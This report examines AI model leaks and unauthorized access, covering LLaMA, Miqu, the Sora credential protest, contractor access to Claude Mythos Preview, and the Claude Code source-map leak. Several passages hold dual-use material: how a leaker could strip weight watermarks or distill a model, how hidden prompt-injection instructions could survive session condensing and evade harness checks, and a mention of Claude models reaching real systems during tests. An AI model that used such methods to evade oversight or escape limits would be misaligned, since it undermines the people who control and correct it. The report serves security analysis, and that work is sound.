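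Meta also planned to give an independent board within the company the power to review safety standards and decide whether to release a model, according to 설 (2026), in *저커버그, '폐쇄형' 오픈AI·앤트로픽 정조준*. It released the weights of Muse Spark on October 15. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model had extra safety training because its weights would be open, and it met the release thresholds in the company's framework for the most severe risks. Three years earlier, the senators had asked whether Meta had any such policy.

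By October, however, Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model, as the company had just launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it keeps proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta to work on its Superintelligence Labs, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

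In 2023 Meta sent LLaMA to approved researchers and relied on their promise not to pass it on, but the model leaked. Meta has since largely stopped relying on such promises. In 2026 it lets the public download its second-best model and keeps the best one closed. Wang's reasons for this policy, as Kitson reports them, do not include the LLaMA leak, so it would be a guess to say that the leak led to it.

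### What people did with LLaMA

Many people expected the leak to cause harm quickly. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told everyone to get ready for personalized spam and phishing. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered that people had been warning of a wave of malicious use for a while and that there seemed to be no documented cases. But The Verge quoted them only five days after the leak, so their observation was about earlier models and provided little evidence about LLaMA.

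By June the senators had two examples, neither of which amounts to serious harm. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which is deceptive but falls well short of fraud. Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA, had given false and troubling answers before Stanford took it down. It came from the kind of academic group that Meta had meant to help, and the headline of the news article the senators cited gave rising costs as another reason for closing it.

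In November 2024, Reuters reported that China's army had built AI applications for military use on an early version of Llama. Goldman mentions the report but doesn't say which version. Llama 2 could be downloaded without a leak, but China's army would probably have needed a leaked copy to use the original LLaMA. Without knowing the version, we can't count the case as harm from the leak. It is better evidence about open weights in general, since an army can use any public weights, however they became public.

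The leak's benefits are easier to find, but they are also easy to overstate. On March 10, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers that many tools for running models at home still use. The program contains no weights, so Gerganov did not need a leak to publish it. In April, Justine (2023), a programmer who had made it load models faster, was telling new users to request access from Meta. Still, the leak probably contributed a lot to the program's rapid spread, because far fewer people would have been interested in it if only approved researchers had the model.

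Alpaca depended on the leak even less. Stanford's researchers could apply to Meta like any other academics, and their method needed only the smallest LLaMA. Outsiders who wanted to repeat the work did need the weights, and for many the torrent was the easy way to get them. The leak seems to have brought many more people into the work, though neither project strictly needed it. Hobbyists made progress quickly. Even the smallest version at first needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, but Analytics India Magazine described users getting LLaMA to run on a single consumer graphics card over the first weekend.

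Stella Biderman argued that the leak would reduce trust between companies and academics and make it harder for people to release their work. She directs EleutherAI, a nonprofit that itself publishes open models, so she had no general objection to openness. Meta was more open with its next model, but other companies may have quietly become more reluctant to release their work.

The leak's effect also depends on how long the public would otherwise have waited for a comparable model. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, told VentureBeat in June 2023 that LLaMA was better than earlier open models but not dramatically bigger. By then an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better still. If he was right, the leak gave the public a model of this quality about three months early.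 Without Falcon, the public would still have had Llama 2 less than five months after the leak, although Meta might have kept that model closed if LLaMA had stayed private.

The LLaMA leak meets the test for a near miss because a barrier failed and a small change would have led to serious harm. The barrier was the recipients' promise not to share the weights, and the change would have been sending out a more dangerous model through the same request form. That change was realistic in early 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after the leak that the capabilities of such models were broadly unknown, so distributing them widely meant "rolling the dice" on somebody finding a dangerous one. Anthropic sells access to closed models and had a commercial interest in this argument, but the senators also found little sign in Meta's published documents that Meta had looked for ways to abuse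 LLaMA. If Meta didn't look, it was partly luck that there were so few.

### The Miqu leak

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous person linked to it on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equaled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early user tests, and came second only to GPT-4 in one. It used Mistral's prompt format, and people guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantized". Some suspected that Mistral had leaked the model itself, because the company was known for releasing models without explanation.

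Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model (quoted in VentureBeat). Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly offer something to a few selected customers. The leaked model therefore depended on Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly, which the LLaMA leak had encouraged.

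Mistral did not try to suppress the copy. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder saw no sign of a plan to remove the files. Mensch had good reasons to be relaxed, since the model was old, Mistral had by his account distributed it "quite openly", and a takedown would have come too late. Someone had already converted the compressed weights back into a longer number format. The conversion can't restore the precision lost in compression, but it makes the model easier to fine-tune.

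Miqu was barely a near miss for the public, because Mistral had already given away a model of similar ability and the leak gave criminals little they didn't have. It was closer to an accident for Mistral, because the leaked model outperformed Mistral Medium, the company's strongest, in some tests. The leak could realistically have been worse if an employee with access to a newer model had leaked that instead. Mensch hinted in the same post that better models were coming, and announced no change in how Mistral shared models with early customers.

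### How a watermark identifies a leaker

A watermark in a model's weights is a pattern of small changes that the developer can detect but that hardly affect the model's answers. To trace leaks, the developer gives each recipient a copy with a different pattern. To distinguish 40 recipients, the pattern must encode at least 6 bits, because 5 bits allow only 2^5 = 32 different codes.

Mistral has not explained its method, but a simple hypothetical scheme shows the principle. The developer gives each recipient a six-bit code and uses a secret key to choose six groups of a million weights each, scattered across a model of 70 billion. It raises every weight in a group by a tiny amount if the corresponding bit is 1 and lowers it if the bit is 0. This changes less than 0.01% of the weights. If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, averages the differences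 within each group, and reads the code from the signs of the six averages.

Compression rounds every weight and so adds an error to each. Suppose that the mark shifts a weight by 1% of the typical spread of the weights, and that rounding moves it up or down at random by about 10%. In any single weight, the error is ten times the size of the mark and hides it completely. Averaging a million independent errors shrinks them by a factor of √1,000,000, or 1,000:

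10% ÷ 1,000 = 0.01%, compared with a mark of 1%.

The mark is now 100 times larger than the error, so the developer can read it easily. Rounding would erase a mark stored in the last digits of individual weights.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but those changes depend on the new training examples and should be unrelated to the secretly chosen groups, so the effects of a little fine-tuning should mostly average out in the same way. More extensive training might obscure the mark. People who know or suspect that the mark is there can also try to remove it, for example by adding noise or by averaging the model with a related one, though this usually reduces the model's quality. Two recipients can compare their copies to see exactly which weights differ. If someone trains a new model on the leaked model's answers, the new weights won't contain the mark at all.

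A six-bit watermark can give each of 40 recipients a distinct code, but it is too short to support an accusation. If a leaker scrambles the mark so that the developer reads a random code, the chance that this code belongs to one of the 39 innocent recipients is 39/64, or about 61%. With 32 bits, the chance falls to 39/2^32, or about one in 110 million. A developer that wants to act on a watermark therefore needs a code much longer than six bits, and a model has ample room for one.

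A watermark also identifies only a copy, so if Mistral marked one copy per customer, the mark would have identified the company but not the employee. Finding the employee would have required the customer's help, a separate mark for each person with access, or a confession. Mensch mentioned the watermark and the employee in the same sentence but did not say that the watermark had led Mistral to the employee, and Mistral is not publicly known to have used it to find the source.

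A watermark may be most useful for discouraging leaks, but that requires recipients to know about it beforehand and expect consequences. Neither episode suggests that this works well. LLaMA's leaker had received a personal link and shared the model anyway. Mensch answered the Miqu leak with a joke, and neither company publicly punished anybody. Tracing a leak also can't recall the copies, just as deleting WizardLM-2 didn't.

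### Does gating weights work?

People drew opposite conclusions from the LLaMA leak. Ladish and the senators thought Meta should have controlled the weights more tightly. Presser and Di Ferrante welcomed the result. Di Ferrante argued that open systems prevent a monopoly by the few companies able to run complex models, and Presser expected the gains to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. Some supporters of openness had a commercial stake, as Clark did on the other side. Vipul Ved Prakash, who called the senators' letter misguided, ran a company building open models.

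Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a balance and had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model that was still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. Either side could use his assessment, as a reason to enforce the restrictions properly or to drop them.

If, for illustration, each recipient independently had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients would be 1 − 0.999^n.

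| People with a copy of the weights | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 40 | 4% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

With 1,000 recipients, keeping the overall chance of a leak below 5% would require each person to have less than a one in 19,500 chance of leaking. No application form can select people that reliably. The risk depends on how many people can copy the files, not how many organizations receive them, so a developer that gives a model to 40 companies with 25 such employees each is relying on 1,000 people.

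Those who think gating is futile are therefore probably right about sending weights to a large group, but a developer has alternatives to open release. It can send the weights to ten people, or keep the model on its own servers and let researchers use it there, as the senators suggested. Hosted access can prevent research that needs the weights themselves, and Meta shared LLaMA to enable such research. A restricted environment on the developer's computers might allow much of it, but would also have to limit outbound data so that nobody could copy the weights out.

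A second argument that gating is futile is that someone else will soon publish an equally good model. With LLaMA, this happened within about three months. Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter, also doubted that spammers would bother with language models when they had much cheaper methods. If spam is the worst likely misuse, three months of secrecy matter little, and Meta lost almost nothing by giving up on gating. But three months could matter for a model that finds security flaws as well as Claude Mythos Preview does, because software companies could fix many of those flaws before criminals have an equally good tool.

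## Access shared without permission: Sora and Claude Mythos Preview

People with hosted access to a model can let others use it, though they can't pass on its weights. Artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora did this openly in November 2024 to protest against the company. In April 2026 a private online group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly out of curiosity, and Anthropic didn't find out for about two weeks. Both developers could end the access once they knew, so the possible harm depended on how quickly they found out and what the model had produced by then.

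### How artists opened Sora to the public

OpenAI showed videos made with Sora in February 2024 but kept the model private. Over the next nine months, more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests to it, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024).

On November 26, some of the artists in this program put up a page on Hugging Face called PR-Puppets, where anyone could type a description and get a video of up to ten seconds. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, found that it sent each request to OpenAI's own service with a fixed credential, as reported in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). OpenAI's server therefore accepted a stranger's request as if it came from an approved tester, and the page worked without containing a copy of Sora.

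People shared the page on X and long queues formed. After three hours OpenAI suspended access for every artist in the program, including those not involved in the protest. By then visitors had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* by Jake Elwes (2024), an artist and one of the organizers.

A limit on each tester's use would have been a simple barrier. On average, a tester made about

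500,000 requests ÷ 300 testers ÷ 270 days ≈ 6 requests a day.

The 217 videos amount to about five weeks of one tester's normal use. Even if the organizers had spread the requests over five credentials, each would have used a week's worth in three hours. With a single credential and a limit of 50 requests a day, the page would have stopped working after about 40 minutes. An artist making a film might need more than 50 in a day, but could ask for a higher limit. The protesters described their access as unlimited, so OpenAI apparently had no such limit.

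### The artists' case and OpenAI's reply

In *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, an open letter on the page, Elwes, Akten and colleagues explained the protest. They wrote that OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, red teamers (people who probe a model for weaknesses) and creative partners. They had come to believe that OpenAI was luring them into "art washing", or using them to tell the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists.

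The signatories complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion. A competition would select a few of them to have their films screened, which they called minimal compensation next to the publicity OpenAI would get. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The signatories said they didn't object to AI as an artistic tool, and recommended several open video models that artists could run themselves. Two weeks later, Elwes also raised copyright, asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs wasn't off limits to OpenAI.

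OpenAI rejected the accusations, saying that participation was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool. It said they only had to use it responsibly and keep confidential details private during development. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI had been glad to give the artists free access and would continue supporting them through grants, events and other programs.

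OpenAI's reply fairly answers the charge of exploitation, since nobody had to take part and many people wanted access. It doesn't address the approval rule, which testers could avoid only by leaving. The rule may have had a safety purpose, because staff could catch misleading videos before they circulated. But it also let OpenAI decide what the public saw of an unfinished product, as the artists had argued.

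### What became of Sora

OpenAI launched Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 9, thirteen days after the protest. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) described the launch version as Sora Turbo, and Blaho had concluded that the leaked page probably ran a "turbo" variant too. The leak may therefore have given the public much the same product less than two weeks early. OpenAI initially limited most users' ability to make videos of real people and tested that feature with a small group of early users.

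The system card, published the same day, has a section on what OpenAI learned from the early artists. Their feedback persuaded OpenAI to let paying users download videos without a visible watermark and to give artists more freedom with some sensitive subjects. The section does not mention the leak or the testers' pay or terms, and there is no public sign that OpenAI changed the pay or terms. OpenAI does not appear to have taken legal action against the protesters.

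Sora's later history seems unrelated to the protest. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a successor with sound and its own app in September 2025. Six months later the company announced that it would discontinue both the app and the API, citing the need to focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The website and app closed on April 26, 2026, and the API was to follow in September, as OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* told customers. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company wants to bring Sora back.

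### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not make the model generally available. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working programs to exploit them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had complete attacks by morning.

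The company therefore offered the model to defenders first, through a program called Project Glasswing. The Next Web reports 11 launch partners besides Anthropic and about 40 further organizations, while other outlets report 40 in total. Anthropic also provided $100 million in credits for using the model. Mozilla, which had access, said within two weeks that it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

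Anthropic expected competitors to have similar models in six to 12 months, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. It wanted defenders to fix as much as possible before then. Attackers who gained access to the model during those months would have reduced that head start.

### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg broke the news on April 21 in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on documents and one person who asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal. That person said a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the person said the group had not used it for cybersecurity purposes and supported the account with screenshots and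 a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that member's access with guesses about where the model was. The forum follows unreleased AI models, and its members reportedly acted out of curiosity.

Anthropic confirmed much less at the time. It told the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (AFP story, published by Daily Sabah as *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, 2026). It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. It didn't say who the users were, when they had got in or what they had done.

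Nearly four months later, on August 14, Anthropic published a risk report on its models that appears to describe the outcome. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, adds that they had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks.

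This is probably the episode Bloomberg reported, although neither summary of the August report names Bloomberg. The month, model, vendor route and duration all match (April 7 to April 21 is two weeks). The details differ slightly, as Bloomberg's source described a private group with one contractor, while Anthropic described several contractors. The source also said the group still had access, while Anthropic said it had cut off access within 90 minutes. Both statements could be true if the tip came from Bloomberg's own inquiries or shortly before them.

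Anthropic's investigation confirmed that outsiders could use the model for about two weeks, the part of the story most damaging to the company. The reassuring claim that the group did no hacking still rests mainly on Bloomberg's source, and anyone in the group would have had good reason to deny hacking whether or not it had occurred.

### Contractors as a way in

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The calculation for gated weights supports his argument, but the group apparently got access another way. Data-labeling vendors employ people to write and rate answers that developers use to train and test models. Although Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners carefully, contractors who helped build its models could reach Mythos Preview without being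 on the partner list.

According to the August report, this second population was about 50,000 people, who had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic left vetting to the vendors, many of which had no screening that could stop even the less capable people who might want a biological or chemical weapon. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of misusing the access, the same illustrative figure as for leaked weights, about 50 would have misused it. Most of this traffic came before Mythos Preview, but the same weakness in vetting would have applied to any model on the platforms.

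For those eleven months, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were also off on the platforms. A setting intended only for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Mythos Preview also ran without these classifiers while the contractors had access to it.

Anthropic still had the conversations themselves, so it asked another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search them for dangerous biology. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts:

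| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What Anthropic's staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Contractors assigned to probe for weaknesses | 378 | A random sample of 30 |
| Other contractors | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. It noted that most of the conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated questions. This is good evidence about ordinary contractors but weaker evidence about anyone who took a red-teaming job to ask dangerous questions, because those questions would have looked like part of the job. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have been hired for such a role before April 2026. Yet its staff read at most 8% of the flagged red-teaming transcripts, so they would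 most likely have missed a single malicious conversation among the 378.

Anthropic's first risk report, in February, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company now has less confidence in that report's conclusions, and said that finding the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three other incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. The cause was different, but Anthropic was again relying on an outside supplier to maintain a limit.

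### Comparing the two leaks

| | Sora | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Public protest | Curiosity, according to Bloomberg's source |
| Who could use the model | Anyone who found the page | A handful of people |
| How the developer found out | The artists announced it | An outside tip |
| How long the access lasted | About three hours | About two weeks |
| Time from discovery to shutdown | Under three hours | 90 minutes |
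| Most serious plausible harm | Deceptive or abusive videos | Attacks using unpatched flaws |
| Source | Elwes; Goldman; OpenAI | Bloomberg; The Next Web; rud.is |

Once Anthropic knew about the leak, it took only 90 minutes to contain it, less than half a percent of the two weeks the leak lasted. Earlier detection could therefore have shortened the leak far more than a faster shutdown.

The protesters had written OpenAI a public letter, so the company's three-hour response doesn't show that its detection was any better. If a tester had quietly lent a credential to one friend who used Sora as much as an average artist, OpenAI would have seen about 12 requests a day from that credential instead of six. That is well within normal use. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this ever happened.

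Sora is at most a weak near miss. The testers' duty of confidentiality failed as a barrier, and a scammer with the same credential could have tried to make videos impersonating people. But OpenAI runs its filters on its own servers, so they could still apply to strangers' requests, and the company found no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in cybersecurity, weapons or autonomous action. Mythos Preview is a much clearer case. Serious harm would have required only a group member who wanted to break into something, or who sold the access to someone who did. If the group really did no hacking, its members' choice prevented the harm, and Anthropic had no control over that choice.

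Lindner went further and said that if a random online forum could get into the model, China already had. The forum's success suggests that a state could have gotten in, but it isn't evidence that one did.

### What revoking access can't undo

Shutting off access undid most of the Sora leak, since nobody could then make more videos. The 217 already made stayed in circulation, and Blaho learned some details of the product from the page's code, such as its preset styles.

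With a model that finds security flaws, one answer may be enough to do harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that five people each ask such a model 50 questions a day about possible flaws, and that one answer in 1,000 describes a usable flaw that nobody has fixed. In two weeks they receive 3,500 answers, and the chance of at least one usable flaw is

1 − 0.999^3,500 ≈ 97%.

If the developer revokes their access after three hours, they have only about 31 answers, and the chance is about 3%. Revoking access therefore helps a great deal early on, but the benefit shrinks to very little with delay.

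The danger from such an answer ends only when the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. If the AI developer has kept good logs of the conversations, it can look up which flaws the model described to the intruders and warn the makers of the affected software. This is an advantage over gated weights, but some customers pay for an arrangement in which the developer keeps no logs.

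Anthropic now plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to rud.is, partly because it has caught attacks through stolen accounts only by examining many requests together. Thirty days would cover a two-week leak discovered on its last day. If a leak were discovered two months after it began, the earliest and perhaps most useful conversations would already be deleted.

Intruders can also use a model's answers to train a model of their own, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counts distillation as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy gets measurably better at high-risk tasks such as hacking. Collecting 10,000 in two weeks would take about 714 a day, which is a lot to do by hand but easy for a simple program. There is no report that the Mythos group tried. If it had, it would have had its own model, somewhat worse than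 the original, with weights outside Anthropic's control.

### How to judge a deliberate protest

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine often recommend a just culture, in which an organization does not punish honest errors but still holds people responsible for reckless or malicious acts. The Sora protest fits neither category well. The artists acted deliberately, but they didn't do it for gain, and the only harm they intended was mild harm to OpenAI.

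Several things count in their favor. They explained their reasons publicly, and many signed their names, although some organizers stayed anonymous. Elwes says they knew they would lose access to Sora and any place in OpenAI's future programs. They could also reasonably expect little harm, because OpenAI could turn the page off at any time. That expectation is a better basis for judging them than the fact that nothing bad happened, since judging a decision by its result is outcome bias.

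However, the artists had agreed to confidentiality, and they could have made the same case by publishing the letter without the credential, though it would have attracted less attention. Several hundred other testers also lost access because of the protest, at least temporarily, and there is no indication that the organizers had asked them all. A company that let this pass without consequences would suggest to its next testers that a good enough cause entitles them to share their access.

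A proportionate response would be to exclude the people who shared the credential, restore everyone else's access, and then review the program as one would after an accident. Suspending all testers was reasonable for an afternoon, when OpenAI may not have known whose credentials the page used. In its later public statements, OpenAI didn't mention excluding anyone or reviewing the program, so outsiders can't tell whether it did either.

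The same protest with Mythos Preview would deserve a much harsher judgment, even if the protesters had an equally good complaint and nobody misused the model. They would have risked the security of people who had no part in the dispute. A just culture can consider motives, but it also has to consider what someone knowingly put at risk and who would have been harmed.

### Would a grievance channel have helped?

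OpenAI listened to its artists about the product, as its decisions on watermarks and sensitive subjects show, but it may have lacked a comparable way for them to object to the program itself. The letter doesn't mention any attempt to complain privately, so the artists may have had no suitable channel, or may not have trusted or wanted one.

Some of the complaints look easy to settle. Paying each of 300 testers $1,000 would have cost $300,000, a tiny sum for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI could also have replaced prior approval of every video with a short list of forbidden content. These changes might have satisfied enough testers to prevent the protest, although a single tester who remained angry could still have shared access.

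No manager of a testing program could have resolved the dispute over artists' copyright, and people who believed that OpenAI was using them for publicity might have seen an internal complaints office as more publicity. An outside mediator with the power to publish a summary of complaints and the company's responses would have been more credible. A complaints channel reduces the number of people who want to break a rule but doesn't stop those who still do, so it is useful in addition to a limit on each credential but is a poor replacement for one. It would not have helped with the Mythos group, whose members reportedly just wanted to try a model they weren't supposed to have.

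## Code and drafts published by mistake at Anthropic

Unlike the artists who shared Sora and the group that used Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff acted by mistake when they published nearly 3,000 unfinished files in March 2026 and then, by March 31, the source code of Claude Code. Outsiders raised the alarm both times, and Anthropic attributed both exposures to human error. But a slip can publish a whole program only if no safeguard catches it, so these episodes are a good test of how much human error explains compared with Reason's latent conditions.

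### Nearly 3,000 unpublished files

Anthropic's content management system, the off-the-shelf software staff use to write posts and store images and documents for the website, made stored files public by default. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone with some technical knowledge could list the system's files without logging in and then download the unpublished ones.

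Techzine credited the discovery to security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge. Fortune told Anthropic about it on March 26, and the company closed the data store to the public the same day. It is unclear how long the files had been publicly accessible.

Many of the files were unused banners and logos. Others included a document about an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives at an English manor, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access. The public learned about the model and the plan 12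 days before the official announcement.

A spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the files were early drafts that did not involve customer data or core infrastructure, and that Claude and Anthropic's other AI tools had played no part in the error. Reporters had reason to ask about the tools because Anthropic boasts of automating much of its software development with AI agents.

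The drafts could do little harm to the public. A draft about an unpatched software flaw could have done a great deal, and Anthropic was testing a model that found thousands of such flaws. The exposure was a near miss if staff would have put such a draft in the same store before the software's maker had fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell whether they would have. Files exposed this way are becoming easier to find because, as Nolan pointed out, AI coding tools can now automate the search.

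### How a source map works

Anthropic writes Claude Code in TypeScript, a version of the programming language JavaScript in which programmers label the kind of data each variable holds. Before a release, a program called a bundler removes the labels and comments, shortens the names and joins many source files into one. Here is an invented function as a programmer might write it:

```
// Never delete files outside the project folder
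function mayDelete(path: string, folder: string): boolean {
  return path.startsWith(folder);
}
```

The bundler might turn it into this:

```
function a(b,c){return b.startsWith(c)}
```

The short version does the same thing, but the comment is gone and the names no longer mean anything. If the program crashes there, the error message gives a position in the bundle, such as line 1, character 17, which doesn't help the programmer much.

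A source map translates that position back. It is a text file that lists the original file names and variable names, along with a long string of encoded positions. A debugging tool can use these to work out that character 17 of the bundle came from line 3, character 3 of the original. Many source maps also have a field called "sourcesContent", which holds the complete text of every original file so that the tool can display the right line. kuber.studio's *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* (2026) explained that anyone who opens such a map can read the source code, including its comments, in this field.

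Accounts differ on where the source code of Claude Code was. The security company Trend Micro found all of it inside the source map. Axios reported that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* added that anyone could download the archive. Both versions may be true, since Trend Micro also mentioned public storage. If so, Anthropic had two leaks to close, and the access settings on its storage had also failed as a barrier.

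### From the build to the public registry

Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a JavaScript toolset it owns. For version 2.1.88, Bun's bundler processed roughly 1,900 source files with about 512,000 lines and produced a 59.8-megabyte source map alongside the finished program. InfoQ wrote that Bun makes source maps unless developers turn them off. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* instead pointed to a bug that made Bun produce them even for finished products. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the bug was unrelated. These explanations cover only why the map existed, and it would have done no harm if it had stayed on the company's machines.

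The leak happened because the map went into the package. Developers distribute JavaScript programs as packages on npm, a public registry from which anyone can download them. They can control what goes into a package in two ways:

- An exclusion list names the files to leave out, and everything else in the folder goes in. If someone forgets to add a file to the list, the public gets it.
- An inclusion list names the files to put in, and nearly everything else stays out. If someone forgets a file, the program may not run, and testers will probably notice.

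An inclusion list is safer, but it doesn't help much if it includes a whole folder and the bundler writes its source map there. InfoQ recommended using either list properly, or running a standard npm command that shows what a package would contain without publishing it. Anthropic does not appear to have said which method it used.

Version 2.1.88 reached npm on March 31, though *Inside Claude Code* gives the date as March 30. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, found the map and announced it on X on March 31, in a post that drew about 30 million views. Within hours, people had put the code on GitHub and others were making forks, copies that stay linked to the original repository. The Hacker News counted more than 82,000 forks of one public copy. Anthropic withdrew the version, and the public version numbers now skip from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89, according to PiunikaWeb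 (2026).

### What the code gave away

Readers of the code found about 40 tools for the model, each with its own permission check, and the logic Claude Code uses to run several agents in parallel and manage their memory. They also found finished features that Anthropic had not released. One, named KAIROS, lets Claude Code keep working in the background while the user is away. Another is a virtual pet that sits beside the input box. The unreleased features were probably the most valuable part for competitors because outside developers had already worked out much of how the existing product operated, as Axios pointed out.

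Some of what leaked was useful to attackers. Strangers can hide instructions for the model in the files and web pages that a coding assistant reads, which is known as prompt injection. An attacker who knows where the harness checks for such instructions can look for a way around the checks. The security company Straiker gave a more specific example in The Hacker News. Claude Code condenses the earlier part of a long session, and attackers could now design hidden instructions that survive the condensing and stay active for the rest of the session.

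The leak also exposed one of Anthropic's defenses against distillation. Claude Code can add fake tool definitions to its requests to spoil the data for competitors who train models on the recorded traffic. Competitors who know about the fake definitions can try to filter them out.

People disagree about how much of this was new. A commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who wanted the code already had it, because the bundled program was always public and contained the prompts as ordinary text. That is true of the prompts, and people had rebuilt the tool before. But half a million lines of code take much longer to understand without comments and meaningful names.

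The leaked files did not include customer data, credentials or model weights, so anyone running the harness still had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude or connect another company's model.

Criminals soon used the leak to spread malware. The security company Zscaler found GitHub repositories that claimed to hold the leaked code but installed programs for stealing data and relaying network traffic, according to The Hacker News. Any victims suffered real harm, but the leak served only as a lure. In March, a similar campaign had spread the same two programs through fake installers for other software, OpenClaw, so these criminals would probably have imitated another popular download without the leak.

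The leak was a near miss for users of Claude Code, and an unrelated attack on the same day shows how it could have been worse. *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (CodePawl, 2026) describes how attackers hijacked a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of axios, a widely used npm package that Claude Code depends on. For about three hours, anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm could have received a program that gives attackers remote control of a computer. If the stray file in version 2.1.88 had contained a key for publishing Claude Code, attackers could have released a malicious version of Claude Code itself. Nothing suggests that such a key was near the package, but a release process that misses a 60-megabyte file could easily miss a short text file containing one.

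### Who or what was at fault

Anthropic told reporters that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The denial of a breach is fair in that nobody broke in, and Shou downloaded a file that Anthropic had made available to everyone. But customers would learn little from this distinction about whether the company can keep a secret.

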